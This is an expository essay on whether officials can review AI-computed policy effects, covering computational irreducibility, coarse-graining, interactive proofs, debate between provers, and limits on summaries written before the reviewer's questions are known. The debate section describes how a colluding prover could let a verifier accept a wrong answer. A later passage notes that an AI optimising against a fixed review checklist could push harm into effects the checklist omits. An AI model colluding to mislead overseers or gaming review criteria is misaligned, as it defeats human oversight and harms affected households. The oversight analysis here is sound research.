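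Wolfram holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behaviour that one can predict with little computation, and that scientists mostly study these. The effects an official asks about when reviewing a plan may or may not fall inside such a pocket.

### What irreducibility means

Wolfram never defined computational irreducibility precisely. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye object that his wording, taken literally, is too strict. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and convert only the last one back. It would never pass through the system's own intermediate states, but it wouldn't be a real shortcut.

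Zwirn and Delahaye's definition allows for such programs. Let T(n) be the time that the most efficient step-by-step simulation takes to reach state n. A process is irreducible if every program that can find state n for every n must compute an intermediate result for each earlier state along the way. Each result must be close enough to its state that converting it into that state takes a negligible share of T(n)/n, the average time per step. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if a process is irreducible, no program that works for every n can be faster than the simulation by more than a constant factor.

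The words "for every n" are essential because for any single n there is always a fast program, one that contains the answer and prints it. Irreducibility therefore doesn't prevent a short summary of a particular plan's effects. It implies that somebody has to do the computation before anyone can write the summary, but someone other than the official can do it.

Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility through logical depth, for example by requiring the depth of state n to grow like n². They rejected the idea because a process might produce only a yes or a no at each step, and a single bit can be neither deep nor complex. Depth is defined for one string, and the shortest program may differ for each string, whereas irreducibility concerns a whole sequence and the programs that work for all of it.

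Irreducibility also differs from Kolmogorov complexity. Wiles explains in *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility* that complexity limits how short a description can be, while irreducibility limits how much a process can be sped up. The millionth row of rule 30 has about two million cells, and a short program containing the rule and the number one million describes it completely, but the only known way to produce it is to carry out the steps. A record of coin tosses is the opposite case, since it is long to describe but quick to print.

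Zwirn and Delahaye end by listing candidates for irreducibility, including rule 30, rule 110, the factorials and the sequence of prime numbers, but they had not proved that any of them is irreducible. The claim that a housing policy's effects are irreducible is also a conjecture, and it concerns a far messier system.

### Whether irreducible means unpredictable

*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) argues that even a proof of irreducibility would establish less than people often assume. It goes through the possible meanings of "irreducibility" and examines how much unpredictability each one guarantees.

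Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given the right starting row, so by the halting problem no single procedure can tell for every starting row whether the computation will ever finish. But there can still be many procedures that each work for a broad class of cases. An official has one plan and one register, and a theorem about all possible inputs implies nothing about that case.

Another meaning, which includes Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, concerns how running time grows with n. Ghomi's example is a colony of bacteria that doubles in every generation. Computing its size after n generations takes 2^n − 1 additions if the new bacteria are added one at a time, but only n steps if the total is doubled each generation. Doubling is always faster for large n, but an inefficient version of it is slower than adding one at a time until the tenth generation. Results about growth rates apply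 as n goes to infinity and ignore constant factors.

Zwirn and Delahaye cite a theorem showing that an irreducible computation can still be sped up by a constant factor. For any computation that takes f(n) steps, some other machine needs only a chosen fraction of f(n), plus n steps to read the input. That machine packs many symbols into one, which amounts to better hardware. In principle, an irreducible eleven-day run could therefore take an hour on a different machine, and that difference matters a great deal to an official with a deadline.

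Some researchers instead call a process irreducible when predicting it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Ghomi replies that this hardness applies only to exact solutions. He repeats an estimate that a being with every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10^62 centuries to find the shortest route through 100 towns, but that is true only if it tries every route. Specialised programs have found provably shortest routes through thousands of real towns, so his case is stronger than he presents it.

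He then argues that prediction is a matter of degree. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. A forecaster who is right on six days in ten and claims 60 per cent confidence scores 0.48, while the same forecasts made with 90 per cent confidence score 0.66. No real forecast is perfectly accurate, certain and unlimited in range. Ghomi concludes that irreducibility doesn't make anything unpredictable in the ordinary sense, because it rules out only perfect prediction.

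Ghomi mainly criticizes a theory of emergence held by the philosophers Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman. They count a large-scale pattern as emergent if nobody can derive it except by simulation, and they rely on irreducibility to guarantee that there is no other way to derive it. Ghomi argues that if prediction has to be perfect, every natural phenomenon is emergent and the term is useless, but if approximate prediction is enough, irreducibility no longer guarantees that simulation is necessary.

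The argument refutes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that a good approximation exists in any particular case. In the routing problem, for example, fast methods come close to the shortest route when the towns are on a map. If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, no polynomial-time method can always find a route within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P equals NP.

An approximation also has to be accurate enough for the decision. If the official's threshold is 50,000 households and a quick estimate of 48,000 could be wrong by 5,000, the official still needs the result of the full run.

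### A universal computer with a fixed number of balls

Some statements about an irreducible process may need no approximation, as in Edward Fredkin's billiard-ball model of computation. A ball at a certain place and time stands for a 1, and its absence stands for a 0. *Universal Cellular Automata Based on the Collisions of Soft Spheres* (2008) explains that a place where two balls may collide works as a logic gate, because a ball comes out along certain paths only if another ball didn't knock it away. Mirrors steer the balls from one gate to the next.

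The physicist Norman Margolus turned the model into a cellular automaton on a grid. Its rule works on two-by-two blocks of cells, which shift one cell diagonally at every other step. Only two arrangements within a block change. A lone black cell moves to the opposite corner, and two black cells on one diagonal move to the other diagonal. A ball consists of two black cells. *Crystalline Computation* describes the automaton as universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right starting pattern.

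Yet the number of black cells never changes. A block with one or two black cells has the same number after each step, and all other blocks stay as they are. The number of balls is therefore fixed.

Suppose engineers encoded the five-year benefit model as a pattern of four million black cells and ran it for 10^15 steps. Anyone could say immediately and with certainty that the final pattern will have four million black cells. But finding out whether a ball will emerge from a particular channel, which might answer the official's question, could require running all 10^15 steps.

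The automaton also allows walls that no ball can penetrate (*Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, 2017), so one can predict what happens inside a walled region while ignoring everything outside it.

Real plans can have similar features. If the law fixes a benefit's budget at £2 billion a year and requires the agency to spend all of it, we can state total spending in the fifth year without a simulation, even if working out who receives the money takes eleven days. If the change cannot affect pensioners, directly or indirectly, one sentence can say so for all of them. Such statements are short, exact and easy to check. But someone has to notice that the total is fixed or that a group cannot be affected, and the official may care more about who is harmed than about the total.

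### Coarse-graining

Finding a fixed quantity is a special case of finding a simpler rule that governs a less detailed description of the system. In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such rules systematically among the 256 elementary automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*.

Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of a cellular automaton into supercells of N cells each and chose a table that translates each possible pattern of a supercell into a single colour. The translation is valid if there is a simpler rule for which, from every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then translating gives exactly the same row as translating first and running the simpler rule for one step. For supercells of four cells, they tried all 65,534 two-colour tables that don't give every pattern the same colour. They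 used a different search for tables with more colours.

Rule 146, which produces apparently random patterns, is an example of a success. If a supercell has three cells and counts as black only when all three are black, the blurred picture follows rule 128. Under that rule, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A solid block of 30 black cells is ten black supercells. If no other supercell is entirely black, the block shrinks to eight supercells, then six, and disappears after five steps of rule 128, or 15 of rule 146. This calculation is trivial, but it does not predict the random-looking speckle that surrounds the block and remains after it has gone.

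Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one valid translation for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow used a faster method to search every two-colour table for supercells of up to seven cells. They found 56 new links between rules, but none for those 16. A search by Dzwinel and Magiera, described in *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2021), seems to leave only rules 30 and 45 and their negations without any translation. Song and Grochow point out that there is no known way to prove that a rule has no translation at any size.

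The figure of 240 can look too favorable, because a valid translation may preserve very little detail. Under rule 110, the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If that pattern counts as black and every other pattern as white, the blurred picture turns white after one step and stays white. This counts as a success, although the picture shows only that 01010 never comes back. Other translations of rule 110 keep nearly all the detail. With supercells of six cells, the best one merges just two of the 64 patterns.

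Israeli and Goldenfeld call rule 110 a proven case of irreducibility, while Zwirn and Delahaye list it as an open one, because they define irreducibility differently. Israeli and Goldenfeld infer it from the fact that rule 110 can carry out any computation. Zwirn and Delahaye require a proof that no program can find the nth row substantially faster than simulating the rule step by step.

For plan review, the main limitation is that the system determines which coarse-grained descriptions of it are valid. In the longer paper *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld write that an observer can choose only among the descriptions the system permits. Those descriptions may not answer an official's question. For example, a valid description of rule 146 gives the fate of large black blocks, but not the colour of cell 500 after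 a million steps.

The same test applies to a benefit model that works with district averages. The averages have a rule of their own only if any two registers with the same averages today lead to the same averages later. This condition could easily fail if two districts have the same average rent, but one has a few very expensive homes and the other has none. The model may still be a useful approximation, but unlike the 240 rules, it would not be exact.

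### One-bit answers that take a long time to find

Some yes-or-no questions have no shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem, which Zwirn and Delahaye cite, implies that enough extra computing time always lets a computer answer more of these questions. For example, a computer can answer some questions in about n²·(log n)² steps, where n is the length of the question, but not in about n² steps.

The proof defines one yes-or-no question for each program p. The correct answer is "no" if p replies "yes" within a fixed number of steps when given its own text as input, and "yes" otherwise. A computer can answer any of these questions by running p for that many steps and reversing the result, which takes slightly longer than the limit because the computer also has to count the steps. No program q can answer all the questions within the limit, because the correct answer to the question about q is the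 opposite of any reply q gives in time.

Blurring the answer doesn't help here, because a single bit has no coarser version, and computing it still takes a long time. But the theorem is about whole families of questions. For any one question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is right, and the difficulty is knowing which. The theorem also doesn't rule out a fast method that gets most of the questions right, and real questions about plans may be easier than questions constructed to be hard.

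Zwirn and Delahaye show that a universal machine, which can run any program, cannot be sped up by more than a factor of about (log n)². No AI system or software package can therefore provide a large shortcut for every model that an agency might write, though it may provide one for a particular model that has some structure to exploit.

Someone who has run the model can often state the result in a few bits, and the official can read it in a second. But the official still has to decide whether to trust it, since a verdict that short contains almost no evidence of the computation behind it.

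### Checking a computation without repeating it

Interactive proofs are one way to supply the missing evidence. A prover with a powerful computer claims that a computation gives a certain answer, and a verifier with a weak computer asks the prover questions that depend on random choices. If the claim is true, an honest prover can always convince the verifier. If it is false, any prover, however powerful its computer, has only a small probability of convincing the verifier.

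In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum devised an interactive proof for delegated computation, in which a weak computer (the verifier) hands its work to a strong one (the prover). They treat the computation as a circuit in layers, with the input at the bottom and the answer at the top, and encode the values in each layer as a polynomial. The verifier asks a few random questions to reduce the prover's claim about one layer to a claim about a single point on the polynomial of the layer below. This repeats until the claim is about the input, and the verifier checks that claim directly.

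The method works because two different polynomials rarely agree. If they have degree 30, they can have the same value at no more than 30 points, so a verifier who picks one of a billion points at random will miss the difference at most 30 times in a billion. A prover who lies about the answer almost always has to lie about each following layer too, down to the input, where the verifier can easily detect the lie.

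According to *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the honest prover needs only polynomial time, and the verifier's running time is proportional to

σ · (n + D · polylog(S)).

Here n is the length of the input, S is the size of the circuit, and polylog(S) is some fixed power of log S. A larger σ makes a successful lie less likely. D is the number of layers, which is the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. (Engineers call it the circuit's depth, but it is not logical depth.)

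The table applies the formula to the benefit model, with 10^15 steps. The figures are rough because they treat the polylog term as the square of log2(S), about 2,500, and leave out σ and constant factors.

| Longest chain of dependent steps | Verifier's steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 2.5 seconds |
| 10^9 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 42 minutes |
| 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 29 days |

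Running the model directly takes less than twelve days, so using the proof in the last row would be slower. The savings come from steps that can run at the same time, such as separate calculations for a million households. An irreducible process may have few such steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) notes that predicting many cellular automata is P-complete, a class of problems that researchers believe parallel computers cannot speed up much. This kind of proof is therefore least useful for the computations Wolfram has in mind.

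One way around the problem is to use an interactive argument, whose guarantee holds only against provers that run in polynomial time and assumes that they can't break the cryptography. Cryptographers have designed such arguments so that the verifier's work hardly grows with the length of the computation, even if every step depends on the one before.

### Debate between two provers

AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two provers argue for opposite answers, and a weaker verifier decides who wins. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) describes a simple form called cross-examination. One prover, Alice, carries out the whole computation and writes down every intermediate value. The other, Bob, either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier checks only that gate.

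Naming one gate in a computation with 10^15 gates takes 50 bits. The verifier also reads the gate's two inputs and its output, for a total of 53 bits. If Alice wrote 0 as the output of an AND gate whose inputs are both 1, she loses. An official with no technical training could check this.

The other participants do much more work. Alice's transcript is 10^15 bits long, or about 125 terabytes, and she mustn't be able to alter it once Bob has replied. Bob has to find any error, but he can check the gates in any order because Alice has already written down their values. A million processors that each check a billion gates a second would finish in one second, even if Alice had to compute the values one after another. In the layered proof, such a long chain of dependent steps removes the savings.

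The verifier does depend on Bob to point out errors, however. If he misses one, or has agreed with Alice to overlook it, the verifier accepts the wrong answer. If he objects to a correct gate, the verifier checks the gate and Bob loses. To catch errors, debate therefore needs at least one prover who is both honest and able to do the work, while a proof with a single prover does not.

The amount of computation the honest prover needs also matters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that the original definition of debate allowed the honest prover unlimited computing time, which no real system has. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest prover must be able to win in polynomial time against an opponent with unlimited power. The verifier's time may grow no faster than the length of the input, and it can consult an oracle, a source of answers from outside the computation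 such as a person's judgement, only a few times.

Recent work reduces the demands further. *How to Avoid Debate* looks for proofs that need only one prover and few consultations of the oracle. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (September 2026) deals with a verifier that can follow only one of the places where a machine is reading its input. The verifier picks that place at random and keeps the choice secret. The prover has to report what the machine reads at every place, so the verifier has a chance of catching any false report. Repeating the debate makes the chance of error as small as desired, and the number of random choices doesn't grow with the length of the input.

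### The model and the world

All these methods certify that a stated program, run on stated data, gives a stated answer, but not that the program describes the world accurately. If the rent model assumes that landlords never leave the market, a flawless proof can show that it predicts 30,000 losses when the real figure is 80,000. An out-of-date register can cause the same kind of error. The proof also covers only the question the official asked, so an official who changes the question after reading the answer has to start again.

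Debate can go a little further, because Bob could attack an assumption instead of a gate, for example by claiming that landlords did leave when a neighbouring country made a similar change. The verifier can settle a dispute about an AND gate with a table of four entries, but needs evidence from outside the computation to settle one about landlords. The official must judge that evidence or consult someone who can, and the verdict is only as reliable as that judgement.

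## Whether a summary can be written before the reviewer's questions are known

A proof or a debate settles one question, which the official has to state first. In most reviews, the official reads a finished summary and asks questions afterwards, perhaps in a meeting the same day or a year later when something has gone wrong.

Even the best summary will leave some of the reviewer's questions unanswered, because many different records have to share the same summary, and the reader cannot settle any question whose answer differs between those records. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, makes this argument about agents that shorten their own histories before they know what they will need. The argument is sound, but it doesn't measure how bad the problem is. A summary might still answer nearly every question anyone would ask, so we need to know how many bits such a summary takes.

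### Any one of a million questions

The simplest question is whether a particular household is worse off. Suppose the official will ask about only one household, but the writer doesn't know which. Suppose also that the record is arbitrary, so that any string of n bits could turn up, and that the official wants a right answer with probability p whichever household it is. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, call such a message a random access encoding, and they compare it to a compressed telephone directory from which a reader can look up any single number. They prove that the message needs at least

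(1 − H(p)) · n bits,

where H(p) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

The proof uses only entropy and mutual information. Suppose fair coin tosses decide the record, so that the reader starts with n bits of uncertainty. The reader can use the same message to look up every household in the register. Each answer is right with probability at least p, which leaves at most H(p) bits of uncertainty about that household and at most n·H(p) about all of them. The message therefore supplies at least n − n·H(p) bits, so it must be at least that long. This bound holds even if an official plans to ask only one question, because a message that can answer any one of the questions can answer them all.

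| Chance that an answer is right | Bits needed for a million arbitrary bits |
|---|---|
| 60% | 29,000 |
| 75% | 189,000 |
| 90% | 531,000 |
| 99% | 919,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 |

If the official can ask someone who has the record, 20 bits are enough to name the household and one more bit is enough for the answer. That answer is also certain to be correct, whereas an answer read from the 531,000-bit message is wrong one time in ten.

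Ambainis and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly attainable. The writer shuffles the entries, flips some of them, and sends the number of the closest picture in an agreed book, as in Shannon's theorem. The shuffling and flipping follow one of n³ recipes agreed in advance, and the message includes the recipe's number. This gives every household the same small chance of a wrong answer. Without the shuffling and flipping, 90 per cent of the entries would still be right on average, but the errors might always fall on the same households, and the official might ask about one of those. For a million households, the construction needs at most about 140 bits more than the bound.

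Short records do worse than the formula suggests. With two entries and a one-bit message, the formula allows answers that are right 89 per cent of the time, but no such message can do better than a coin toss on both questions. Reporting the first entry, for example, answers one question perfectly but doesn't help with the other.

Outside knowledge doesn't always help. Nayak proves in *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* that the bound still holds if the reader already knows every entry after the one in question. It even holds for messages made of quantum bits, where the argument that relies on reading the message more than once fails because each measurement can disturb it.

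Real records are seldom arbitrary. If each household has an independent one per cent risk of harm, the same reasoning gives about 24,900 bits for answers that are right nine times in ten for harmed and unharmed households alike. But this accuracy is a weak standard when harm is rare, because eleven out of twelve households reported as harmed would be unharmed.

### Every possible decision

Looking up a household is a narrow use of a summary. A summary could instead be meant to serve every decision anyone might base on the evidence. The statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s what this requires, and *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) notes that he credited part of the result to Sherman and Stein.

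In the indirect setting, the writer has evidence about an unknown state of the world. A summary is sufficient in Blackwell's sense if a reader with only the summary and random numbers could generate substitute evidence with the same probabilities as the real evidence, whatever the state. (Kolmogorov's sufficient statistic adapts this idea to a single string.) De Heide (2026), in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, gives a short proof for finite cases that a summary preserves the value of every later decision if and only if it is sufficient. Sufficiency is enough because the reader can generate the substitute evidence and decide as if it were real. She shows that it is also necessary because, if no procedure for generating the substitute exists, there is a decision on which the reader does worse than with the real evidence.

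A summary written before the reviewer's questions are known can sometimes be very short. Suppose an agency tries out a benefit change on 1,000 households, each with the same unknown chance of harm, independently of the others. The number harmed takes 10 bits to record and is all a reader needs for any decision that depends only on that chance. The reader can rebuild a results file that is equally informative about the chance by assigning that many harms to households at random.

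A small change can make any shortening impossible. Suppose a test of the payment system gives one of three results, with these probabilities:

| Result | If the system is sound | If it will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Fair | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bad | 0.10 | 0.70 |

"Good" and "fair" are both three times as likely for a sound system as for a failing one, so a summary can merge them without losing information about whether the system is sound. Suppose instead that a failing system produces "fair" with probability 0.15 and "bad" with probability 0.65. If sound and failing systems were equally likely beforehand, the system is 75 per cent likely to be sound after a "good" result and 67 per cent likely after a "fair" one. An official who approves only above 70 per cent needs to know which result occurred. If the summary merges them, the official estimates 72 per cent in both cases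 and wrongly approves after a "fair" result.

A summary that serves every decision can merge two bodies of evidence only if the ratio of their probabilities is the same under every state. De Heide shows that when no two bodies of evidence meet this condition, the only such summaries are relabelled copies of the evidence. This applies to the household record if the writer knows the record and decisions may depend on any feature of it, because each record is then its own state and no two can share a summary. The summary must therefore distinguish all the possible records, which takes a million bits if any record is possible.

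De Heide points out that a shorter summary may be enough if the decisions come from a restricted class or if a small loss is acceptable.

De Heide also considers the case where a questioner picks one of m separate unknowns only after measurement stops. Each unknown is either plus or minus, and each measurement gives a noisy reading of one of them. The average number of measurements needed is exactly m times the number for a single unknown. If the signal is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation and each answer must be right 95 per cent of the time, her lower bound is about 132 measurements per unknown, or roughly 265,000 for 2,000 districts. This multiplication depends on a measurement in one district giving no information about any other, and de Heide warns against assuming it applies whenever the question is unknown. The accuracy guarantee also fails if somebody picks the question by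 looking through the data for something striking, and many questions about a plan would arise that way.

### Two or three known tasks

*On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (Furutanpey and Bunte, 2026) studies summaries that several people use for different purposes, a case between answering one question and answering every question. A message's task scope is the set of predictions it has to support, with a tolerated error for each, along with what the writer can observe and how the readers may decode the message. The minimum rate is defined as in Shannon's theory, except that a single message must satisfy every tolerance at once.

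A second task can require a longer summary even when its best answer is the same as the first one's. One of their examples, restated here for a benefit, shows this. A harsher rule takes money from a random half of all households. The housing office wants to predict who will fall behind with the rent, and the schools office wants to predict which children will change school. There are two equally common types of household. In one, the loss of money predicts rent arrears correctly 95 per cent of the time but school moves only 55 per cent of the time. In the other, these figures are reversed. The best guess for both offices is whether the household lost money. With the full record, each office would be wrong 25 per cent of the time, and each will accept being wrong 30 per cent of the time.

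If only the housing office reads the summary, the writer can be careful about households where a loss leads to arrears and careless about the rest, where a mistake hardly matters. This takes 0.337 bits per household. The same summary would leave the schools office wrong 44 per cent of the time, because the writer was careless about exactly the households that it needs. To serve both, the writer has to be equally careful everywhere, and the rate rises to 0.531 bits. For a million households, the schools office adds about 194,000 bits, although neither office's best guess has changed. (The figure 0.531 is the same as for random access at 90 per cent because both messages report a fair bit with a tenth of the answers wrong.)

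The increases eventually stop. In a version with three tasks, Furutanpey and Bunte calculate 0.394 bits for one, 0.498 for two and 0.531 for all three. Any further task of the same kind, with the same tolerance, would need no more bits, because a message that conveys the underlying fact with evenly spread errors already satisfies it. Tasks add few bits when they depend on the same facts, but in the random access problem every question depends on a different fact.

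A summary's length is also a poor guide to which tasks it can serve. Suppose losses fall into six equally common bands, numbered 0 to 5, and a summary reports them in pairs (0–1, 2–3, 4–5). A reader can tell exactly which households are in band 2 or above and which are in band 4 or above. Answering both questions takes 1.585 bits per household. If the second question is changed to "band 3 or above", answering both takes only 1.459 bits, but the paired summary can't answer the new question because it merges bands 2 and 3.

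### Writing from someone else's summary

The number of extra bits an added task requires can also depend on what the writer was given. Furutanpey and Bunte compare two writers who must report which of three classes each item belongs to. One sees the class and a sign that shows when a particular mistake would do little harm to a second task, while the other sees only the class. The two need the same number of bits for the original task at every tolerance for error. When the second task is added, the class is still the best answer for it, but the first writer needs 0.635 bits per item and the second needs 0.819, or 29 per cent more, because only the first can put the unavoidable mistakes where they do little harm.

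The researchers then built working codes. A writer who saw the sign met both tolerances with 0.813 bits per item, slightly less than the theoretical minimum for a writer who did not see it. If the class has to be reported exactly, there are no mistakes to place, so the penalty for not seeing the sign disappears.

This is relevant to the layers of AI summaries described at the start, though nobody has tested it there. An early layer could pass on every conclusion correctly but drop the notes on how certain each one was. Later layers would then need more bits to serve a second reader, or would serve that reader worse.

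Furutanpey and Bunte ran a small experiment with photographs on what people can see. They used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that processes a picture in stages. They took the network's internal data at each of four late stages and trained a decoder to turn the data back into pictures. They chose two similar blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, which differ in a chestnut patch on the wing. The patch faded in the pictures rebuilt from later stages. At the last stage, classifiers told the species apart 93.3 per cent of the time from the internal data and 82.5 per cent of the time from the rebuilt pictures.

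With 30 test photographs of each species, the difference is only six or seven birds, but the internal data did better at all four stages. The decoder was trained to minimise the average error per pixel, and a wing patch covers only a few pixels. Someone who checked the network's classification by looking at the rebuilt picture would miss some of the evidence still present in the network.

Sometimes a code made for one task can serve another without being longer. In another experiment, the researchers compressed image data to preserve only the scores for 20 broad categories. A classifier for 100 narrower categories, trained earlier on uncompressed data, got 40.9 per cent right on the compressed version. After retraining on compressed data, it got 60.3 per cent, close to the 63 per cent that is possible without compression. The compressed data still held much of the detail, but using it required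 retraining on labelled examples. On a different set of images, the code trained for broad categories alone lost too much accuracy on narrow ones, and the code that met both limits was 35 per cent longer. A reviewer therefore can't count on a summary to keep details it wasn't written to preserve.

### Later questions about real texts

In practice, summaries consist of words rather than arbitrary bits. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how well later questions can be answered after a text has been cut down for an earlier one. They used 300 paragraphs, each with at least three questions, and showed a language model, gpt-6-luna, only the first question for each paragraph. The model kept the sentences it judged necessary for that question, up to a quarter of the text, and then answered all the questions from those sentences.

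When the model chose which sentences to keep with one question in view, it beat deleting sentences at random by 11.4 percentage points on that question. On the other questions the difference was −0.4 points, with a margin of error that included zero. One paragraph about the poet Pushkin shows why. The known question asked whether he was a published and recognised author, so the model kept the two sentences about his early success. A later question asked what was happening to him in 1820, but the model had cut the sentence about his transfer from the capital.

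The average combines two opposite effects. Scores rose by 4.3 points on later questions that relied on some of the same sentences as the known question, but fell by 2.9 points on those that relied on none of them. For questions with no overlap, a summary tailored to the known question was therefore worse than random deletion.

LLMLingua-2, a program that deletes the least informative words without seeing the question, beat random sentence deletion by 12.5 points on the later questions. Ordinary prose contains many words that a reader can do without, so a general summary can drop some of them whatever the question is. The advantage didn't appear in records of AI agents at work, where later steps needed exact identifiers such as order numbers. This may be because identifiers are much closer to arbitrary bits than ordinary prose is.

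In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) used a small artificial set of prompts to calculate the lowest error possible at each compressed length for any compressor that isn't given the question. Only one of the real methods they tested did better than this limit, and it was given the question.

A summary written before the questions are known can lose a lot of detail. In *MemSIF* (2026), a study of memory for AI agents, 82 per cent of details could be recovered from the raw history, but only 44 to 51 per cent could be recovered when the system chose what to keep before seeing any questions.

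### Listing the concerns in advance

One reply is that nobody needs a summary that serves every decision. Officials who review benefit changes tend to ask about the same things, such as cost, how many people lose out, the largest losses, and the effect on children and disabled people. A summary that answers 100 yes-or-no questions needs at most 100 bits, and one that gives 1,000 figures at 20 bits each needs 20,000 bits, about a page of text. Agencies could write down their questions once and use the list for every plan.

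The evidence partly supports writing a summary before the reviewer's questions are known. Tasks that depend on the same facts add little to its length, and a summary written for a known question also helps with other questions that rely on the same evidence. If most concerns about a plan depend on a few facts, a summary written for a list of questions that covers those facts will answer many questions that aren't on the list.

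The difficulty is with concerns unrelated to anything on the list. The official who learned that all the victims lived in one district hadn't listed geography as a concern before that case. A good list would include it from then on, but at least one plan would already have gone through without it. Based on measurements by Yao and colleagues, a summary fitted closely to the listed questions may serve such a concern worse than a random selection would. A planner who knows the list also has a reason to shift harm into effects that it omits, and an AI system that searches for plans that score well on the list could do the same without anyone intending it. So the list is less reliable for new kinds of plans than for routine ones.

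### Asking instead of reading

The other reply is that a reviewer who can ask questions doesn't need a universal summary. This argument is strong because, at 21 bits per household, the official could ask about roughly 25,000 households before the dialogue took more bits than the 531,000-bit message.

Dialogue can save bits even when the reader wants a copy of the whole record rather than the answer to one question. Ma and Ishwar (2010), in *Interaction Strictly Improves the Wyner-Ziv Rate-distortion Function*, consider a reader who already has information related to the record. They show that the best single message can need more bits than two messages, one in each direction, with the same accuracy, and that it can be longer than their total by an arbitrarily large factor.

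Dialogue requires somebody to keep the detail. If an AI agent has replaced its working notes with a summary, it can at best answer questions about the notes from what the summary contains. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) makes the related point that when an agent keeps everything in an outside store, the limit becomes how much of the store it can find and read, rather than storage. For a plan, someone must keep the model, its inputs and its full output for as long as anyone might have questions. The answers also need checking, and the methods in the previous section can do that for each question once the official has asked it.

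The deeper limit is that the official must know what to ask. Take the household that will lose its home because of an error in the rules. If the official asks whether anyone will be evicted, the answer is yes, and the official can then find the household with twenty more yes-or-no questions ("is it someone in the first half of the register?"), without knowing beforehand where to look. But the theory can't supply the idea of asking about eviction, and an official who never thinks of it can ask thousands of questions about income without learning that anyone will lose their home.

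A reviewer who asks, "Is there anything else I should know?" still relies on the writer to decide what matters. The question is short and covers everything, but the reply is another summary, with all the same difficulties with the distortion measure.

A more promising use of a summary is to prompt questions. The writer could list every kind of effect that the model tracks, with a count beside each. If the two sides have agreed on 500 kinds in advance, the counts take about 10,000 bits. An official skimming the list may notice "evictions: 1" and ask about it, even without having thought of evictions beforehand. The list will still omit any kind of effect that the model doesn't track.

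## Whether the limits can be measured, and what real summaries lose

When an official finds that a summary left out an eviction, the writer can reply that a short message has to leave something out. That may be true, or the writer may have used the space for something less important. To tell which, we need to know the least that any summary of that length must lose. A computer can calculate this minimum for a random source with known probabilities, but for a single record there are limits on what anyone can prove about the minimum.

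### What anyone can prove about a single record

A short program that outputs a record proves that the record is simple, but no program can compute K(x) for every x. In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent formal system also cannot prove that any particular record needs a program longer than some fixed length.

Chaitin's theorem applies to any set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check and that never lead to a falsehood. It states that there is a number L, which depends on the axioms, such that no proof from them can establish that K(x) is greater than L for any particular string x. To see why, consider a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length until it finds one that K(x) is greater than 20,000 for some string x, and then prints x. The program has to contain the axioms, a proof checker and the number 20,000, which might take 10,000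 bits in all. If it found such a proof, it would print x, so K(x) would be at most 10,000 and the proof would have established a falsehood. Since the axioms and rules never lead to a falsehood, no such proof can exist.

By the counting argument, very few lists of 10,000 harmed households have a description much shorter than 81,000 bits. But with the figures above, nobody could prove that a particular list needs even 20,001 bits. If a lottery had picked the households, a short description would be extremely unlikely, and the official could be confident that none exists. That confidence would rest on a judgement about how the list arose. A benefit rule doesn't pick households by lottery, so the official should suspect a hidden pattern.

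For a reader with limited time, the barrier disappears in principle. To prove that no program of 100 bits or fewer prints a record within T steps, we can run every such program for T steps and check. But although 100 bits is only about twelve characters of text, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 such programs, and a computer that checked a billion a second would take about 80 trillion years.

The same imbalance affects inexact summaries. Producing a better summary of the same length proves that the first one lost more than it had to, so an experiment that compares summarisers can reveal avoidable loss. To prove that a loss was unavoidable, one needs a calculation about a whole class of records or a random source, like the one that gave the minimum lengths for the household record.

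### Calculating the curve for a known source

When the source's probabilities and the distortion measure are both known, a computer can find the rate-distortion function with a method that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It looks for two things, namely how often each possible summary comes up overall, and how likely each summary is for each record. Either is easy to work out from the other, so the method alternates between them:

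1. Choose a number λ, the number of bits worth spending to reduce the average distortion by one unit. Guess how often each summary s comes up, and call this q(s). Equal shares will do.
2. For each record x, give each summary a probability proportional to q(s) · 2^(−λ·d(x,s)). Common summaries and accurate ones get more.
3. Replace q(s) with the average of these probabilities over all records, counting each record in proportion to its likelihood.
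4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, then work out the rate and the average distortion.

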